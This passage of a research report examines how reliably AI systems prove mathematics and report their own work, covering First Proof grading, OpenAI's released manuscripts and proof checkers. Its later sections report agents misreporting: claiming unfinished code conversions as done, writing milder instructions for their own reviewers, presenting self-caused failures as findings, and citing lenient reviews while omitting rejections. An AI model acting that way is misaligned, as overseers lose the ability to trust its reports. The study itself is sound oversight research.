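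The contrast suggests that a supervisor could ask a model for the smallest unproved statement instead of a probability. The probabilities given on request were off by a factor of six. An expert can examine the unproved statement, which was short in the example of the two signs.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, writes proofs in ordinary language, then checks and revises them itself. According to Liu, it solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

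When so few answers are right, whether the output is usable depends on the internal checker. Suppose a system answers 700 problems and gets 30 right. The panel of graders that Naik and colleagues built would pass about 26 of the right answers and 94 of the wrong ones, so only 22% of the answers that reached the mathematicians would be right. To raise that to 90%, the panel would have to pass fewer than one in 200 of the wrong answers.

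A mathematician also needs to know whether a correct result is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, with formal versions in Lean. Its proof of problem 397 was valid, but the problem had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the study of 700 problems therefore separates contributions that involve existing literature from other kinds of progress. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra similarly missed existing solutions to the five solved problems it listed as open. Lean cannot reveal these gaps in a model's knowledge of the literature, because it has no record of what people have published outside its library.

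### Ten questions in February

Nobody knows beforehand whether a system could reasonably solve an open problem. *First Proof* removes this doubt by using questions that mathematicians have already answered in private. For the first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Each answer had a proof of at most five pages.

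Systems differed greatly in how they handled questions they couldn't solve. Aletheia withheld four answers and submitted six, and Liu reports that a majority of the expert assessors accepted all six. If six of its ten drafts had been right and it had withheld four at random, the chance of withholding exactly the four wrong ones would have been 1 in 210. The publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs of all ten, and two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

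OpenAI entered a model that it was still training, published the model's attempts, and at first named five that it thought very likely to be correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later named six and described others as promising. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six, and Liu puts the final number of correct proofs at about five. OpenAI's shortlist was therefore also quite accurate, but the company says it drew on expert feedback. The list shows how well OpenAI and its advisers could sort the proofs, but not whether the model could have done so.

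The comparison has other weaknesses. Pachocki called the attempt a one-week side project whose methods left a lot to be desired. The organisers did not verify that any entrant had worked without human help, and the Harvard Mathematics Department notes that it could be hard to tell how much of the work the AI systems had done.

### Thirty referees in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per problem, and three harnesses. A harness is a program that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks the results. The three were ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); and Momus, from Princeton. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus mainly used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

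The thirty referees met at Harvard and graded the proofs under animal names instead of the systems' names. They chose among four verdicts:

- essentially flawless;
- minor revisions, for errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair;
- rejection, for a strategy that nobody could clearly salvage.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers said a flaw was minor if the referee was so confident that a competent specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction.

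The referees disagreed mostly about how serious a proof's flaws were. One found ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem essentially flawless, and another wanted minor revisions. They debated whether its proof about matroids, with the plausible claim that neither cited source supports, deserved rejection or major revisions. One referee placed a ChatGPT proof about operator algebras between those two verdicts. None of the editors' summaries describes a proof that one referee passed and another failed. Agreement between referees does not guarantee that they caught every error, and one warned that the UCLA harness's proof in lattice theory, which all three judged correct, was hard to check line by line. But their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among AI graders, whose mistakes often coincide.

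The editors passed 17 of the 39 proofs, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Their summaries also show which failed proofs included an acknowledgment that they were incomplete.

| System | Passed | Failed | Failed and clearly said the proof was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus | 1 | 9 | 2 |

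ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. Two other Momus proofs were ambiguous. One showed signs that the model had noticed its own error. In the other, the model announced a partial solution and then continued as if it were complete.

A monitor who rejected only the proofs that admitted a gap would therefore have kept 35 of the 39, of which 17 were right, raising the share of sound proofs from 44% to 49%. The admissions were useful. ProofCouncil made real progress on a problem in metric geometry and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. On the same problem, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a line or two from a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

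This pattern was common. The three systems other than Momus produced 13 failed proofs, and in at least six of them the decisive step relied on a citation that did not support it. A monitor can start by opening the cited paper and looking for the theorem, which anybody can do. That check would have caught the invented theorem, but the equilibrium and matroid proofs needed a reader who understood the cited results.

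Experts also seem to have trouble predicting which problems a model will solve. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed the matroid problem, estimated beforehand that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification, but all four systems failed. This is weak evidence, because it is a single problem and the four systems were not independent.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

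In the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave wrong proofs negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing instead of a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar remedy for ordinary benchmarks. Five systems worked on ten new problems for up to 24 hours each, and about thirty reviewers again graded the proofs without knowing which system produced them. They scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately.

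Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report the results by system. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 was the bar for a right answer. Subtracting a system's right answers from its submitted proofs gives the number that fell short of the bar. The last column is a simplified score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for anything else. The real scores were averages over reviewers, so they would differ somewhat.

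| System | Right | Withheld | Submitted but not counted right | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Siege | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| MerLean | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Humanize | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists what each system used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran without a harness. Siege, Anthropic's harness, used Claude Opus 5.5, and MerLean used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. ProofCouncil combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

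Only Siege left problems blank. It ranks above MerLean with a penalty for wrong answers, but would have ranked below it without one. Whether Siege chose well which problems to leave blank depends on how many of its five withheld answers would have been right. With equal rewards and penalties, the threshold for answering is 50%, so withholding the five improved the score if no more than two would have been right. If none would have been right, Siege withheld five of its seven wrong answers and none of its right ones, which is excellent discrimination. If three would have been right, the withheld answers were as accurate as the submitted ones, at three out of five, and withholding them did not help. First Proof publishes the systems' logs, so specialists could grade any drafts that survive.

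GPT-6 Astra's lack of blanks is easier to defend. Under this rule, a model that expects to get seven problems in ten right, but has no idea which seven, should answer all of them. Perfect knowledge of its own errors would have raised GPT-6 Astra's simplified score from 4 to 7, so better self-knowledge could have added at most three points, and the model gained none of them.

Humanize is the clearest failure, with major errors in all ten proofs it submitted. Because wrong proofs were penalised, it would have scored higher by submitting nothing, but a penalty does not enable a system to recognise that its proofs are wrong. The organisers compared Humanize to older leading models and thought it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model of December 2025, which had also produced confident and mostly wrong proofs in the first batch.

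Even with the penalty, the tests were not comparable over time, because the models, the problems and the scoring rule had all changed. By the organisers' count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That count credits ProofCouncil with seven in June, one more than the published verdicts, possibly because it includes a missing answer that the organisers thought would plausibly have passed. ChatGPT's wrong or incomplete proofs fell from five to three, but this could equally be because the model was stronger or because it was more careful.

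### Who decided to abstain

A system may return no proof for at least three reasons. The model may conclude that it has none. A separate check may reject a draft that the model believed in. Or something unrelated to the mathematics may fail, as when ProofCouncil returned nothing in June because of server errors. Two of Momus's failed proofs were clearly labelled as partial, which looks like candour. But its developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four calls, and that one sign of this was a disclaimer inserted by the program that runs the model. A reader could mistake such a disclaimer for the model's own doubt.

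Instructions may also affect whether a system admits gaps in its proofs. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June told it not to return until it had a complete proof, and none of its five failed proofs clearly admitted a gap. The UCLA harness and ProofCouncil, which also used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, each admitted a gap once. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but the lack of admissions from ChatGPT does not show that the model had no doubts, because its prompt asked for an answer that would leave them out.

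In the most careful systems, a procedure decides whether to stop or continue. One such system is Research Math Agents, by Zhao and colleagues. In every round, one model call looks for logical gaps in the current proof. A program works out which claims depend on which and measures how many of the final claims have a finished argument. Another call judges whether the proof establishes the whole statement. A further check tests whether the proof interprets the problem as intended or in a way that makes it trivial. Trivial interpretations spoiled two of ChatGPT's counterexamples in geometric analysis. The system may call a problem solved only if the proof is judged complete and no remaining gap would invalidate the result. Otherwise it can record the strongest partial result it has proved and mark the rest as open.

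The procedure needs only a fresh reading to catch guesses afterwards, so the model doesn't have to know which steps are guesses as it writes them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject in isolation an inference they had just made in a proof. The procedure also seems to help models solve problems. Research Math Agents solved 42.5% of one set of difficult problems, while Claude Opus 4.8, the model it was built on, solved 12.5% alone. That comparison doesn't separate the value of checking from the value of many more attempts and better notes.

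The same uncertainty applies to First Proof's harnesses. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT in June and solved two more than GPT-6 Astra in October. It cost about $3,200 in June, compared with $117 for ChatGPT, and $1,888 in October, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, so it could use far more computing for second attempts as well as for checks. A harness does not always help. MerLean could call GPT-6 Astra but solved only four problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven.

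A system that relies on a checker to decide when to abstain is only as trustworthy as that checker, and a checker built from similar models can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. Jiang and colleagues report results for their own harness, Ansatz, in which a separate model must accept each claim before it enters a shared store of established facts. On the second batch of First Proof, the verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the ten problems, and the researchers counted a partial answer to the tenth as a pass. The best system that the human referees graded had passed six. Jiang and colleagues allowed continued searches, which the referees' trial did not, and they state that their verifier's verdicts differ from validation by experts.

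One of the nine was the metric geometry problem, on which the referees had rejected all four proofs they saw. Ansatz may have found a proof the others missed, or its verifier may have accepted the kind of gap the others left. The verifier's approval is the same in both cases, so a referee still needs to check the proof.

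## Observations: errors in released work

First Proof assigned referees to every proof, but most AI output has no referees. People read the parts that interest them and find errors there.

### One wrong sign, three papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The company described the collection as raw research data. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, and the rest had only prose proofs.

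A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed. A referee who took the construction as established could have checked every line of either borrowing paper and passed it. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error because it would have had to include the construction. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see an error spread this way, and that OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

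Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Scientific American credits outside experts. Someone found it within about a day, so it was probably one of the easier errors to find.

OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, so not every revision fixed faulty reasoning. However, The Conversation reported that a few of the corrected papers had flaws that undermined their conclusions.

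### Known errors are not an error rate

Liu reports that OSVerify, the checking system that found the error in his number theory draft, later found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which he cites to the October release. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions still held after revision.

| What happened | Manuscripts | Share |
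|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew them | 3 of 722 | 0.4% |
| OpenAI withdrew or revised them | 17 of 722 | 2.4% |
| OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake | 11 of 11 | 100% |

None of these shares is the error rate of the collection. The first two count only what somebody had noticed within days, so they miss any errors in manuscripts that nobody has read. The manuscripts are slow to read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts near his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and said that only one had a Lean proof, so Lean may cover some fields much less than the 42% average suggests.

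The third share has the opposite bias. The eleven preprints concern central problems, such as the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions, so they are not a random sample, and Liu works with the team that built OSVerify. "Nontrivial" also includes repairable mistakes. Published papers by people contain many mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5-based checker that looked for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables in papers from leading AI conferences. The checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper for NeurIPS 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. On that basis, about five of the 5.9 would be real, though their severity varies and the average leaves out mistakes the checker missed.

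OSVerify misses errors as well. In a test on First Proof's problems with a deliberately weak model, it caught 58% of invalid solutions at a setting that rejected no more than 5% of valid ones. Repeated checking with different methods can still find errors that one reviewer misses. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a 2022 conjecture in which OSVerify caught a major error that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof again.

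A quick check by a chatbot can also err towards rejection. 24tv.ua reports in *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That verdict does not settle whether the result is correct, because Kim and colleagues found that weaker graders tend to mark down stronger models.

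Estimating the rate of serious errors would take a random sample and referees who read all of it. If specialists refereed 50 manuscripts and found serious errors in five, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Even this rough estimate would take more refereeing than the 39 proofs in First Proof's second batch did.

It would also describe only what OpenAI chose to publish. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On the other problems, the model may have reported that it had no proof, or it may have produced confident wrong proofs that OpenAI discarded. The 722 manuscripts could be the same either way, but a supervisor could put some trust in the model's own claims if it had reported its failures,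 and otherwise could trust only OpenAI's filter. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, told Scientific American that OpenAI should publish the failures too. Khaitan and colleagues published the failures from their 100 conjectures.

Lean certificates remove most errors of reasoning, but they don't prevent complaints about credit. Liu notes that each of the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 had a Lean certificate. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that specialists nevertheless accused the company of using earlier researchers' ideas without credit. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper.

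### Reports that omit what the model can tell

OpenAI's readers could examine the proofs, but people who supervise AI agents often see little more than a summary of hours of work. Ryan Greenblatt describes the result in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026. He drew mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that a program could not easily grade, the agents often stopped early and reported success. They tended to skip the harder parts and almost never volunteered that they might have done a poor job.

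In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program switch between tasks and handle interruptions. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

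This was typical. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it usually replied at once that it had not. Another model combined several solutions to a problem without clearly flagging that one of them cheated, but confirmed it as soon as he asked. The models had the correct information and could give it on request, so more knowledge would not fix these misleading reports, although it might fix a confident error.

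It is harder to say whether the omissions were deliberate. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and he suspects the omissions come from habits the models learned because training rewarded work that looked finished. The model may also have noticed the gap only when the question prompted it to look back over its work.

Asking takes a supervisor a few seconds, but the answers have limits. Greenblatt did not count how often a model says "no" even when it has finished properly. He did notice that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one. The form of the question also affected the answer. When he required an agent to write a set sentence declaring the task complete before it could stop, it sometimes wrote the sentence when the task was incomplete. A direct question can reveal a step the model skipped, but not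 an error in a step it carried out and believes is correct.

### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Greenblatt also used separate AI reviewers, which gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. In harder ones, the agents' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that produced milder reviews. Reviewers' scores could also be a poor guide to progress, because runs with cheating accomplished less but looked better.

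Such a reviewer goes wrong because it reads the worker's own description, so a reviewer from another company could make the same mistake. Greenblatt got better reviews by telling reviewers to distrust existing descriptions and by naming the type of cheating to look for, but a supervisor has to suspect that type of cheating already to name it. His tailored mix of prompts and checks solved about 80% of one problem and about half of another.

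His evidence is based on impressions, not counts. He acknowledges that he gives agents longer and harder tasks than most users do, where he expects this behaviour to be most common, and that he can't always separate bad motives from lack of ability. On tasks that stretch future models as much as his stretched the models he used, he thought it about 70% likely that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely that they would be almost entirely gone. But he expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

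That year ends in April 2027, and the first signs are mixed at best. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The forecast came mainly from experience with Claude, so OpenAI's tests of its own models bear on it only loosely.

### Tasks that the graders do themselves

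Greenblatt judged agents on his own projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models more systematically by giving them its employees' work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

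*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The numbers in its report could all have been accurate, and a reader would have needed to open the failed runs, or repeat them with a higher limit, to see that the token limit had caused the failures.

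In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

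Models' preference for their own output weakens a common safeguard, in which a model produces several drafts and then compares them with an alternative. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Selection also biases Epoch's averages, but against the models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the October average leaves out a success. The tasks also come from a single organisation. But the graders knew what good work looked like and could see faults that an outsider would miss in a polished report.

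### Studies that the graders had already done

A similar test is possible in empirical research when a study is finished but not yet published. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, web access, computing resources and $3,000 to spend on model calls. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

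The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results clearly seemed to come from choices the agent had made after seeing the data. A paper with this flaw can report every number correctly and still support its conclusion badly. He also found the prose so heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and scientists grading a rival version of their own study may be harsh. The record of the agents' own checks is more informative. One agent reviewed its paper ten times and never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly failed to fix them, though neither had spent half its budget. When outside review tools disagreed, the agents gave the most weight to the most lenient one,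 which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. A supervisor who read only those reports would have seen the favourable review and missed the earlier rejections.
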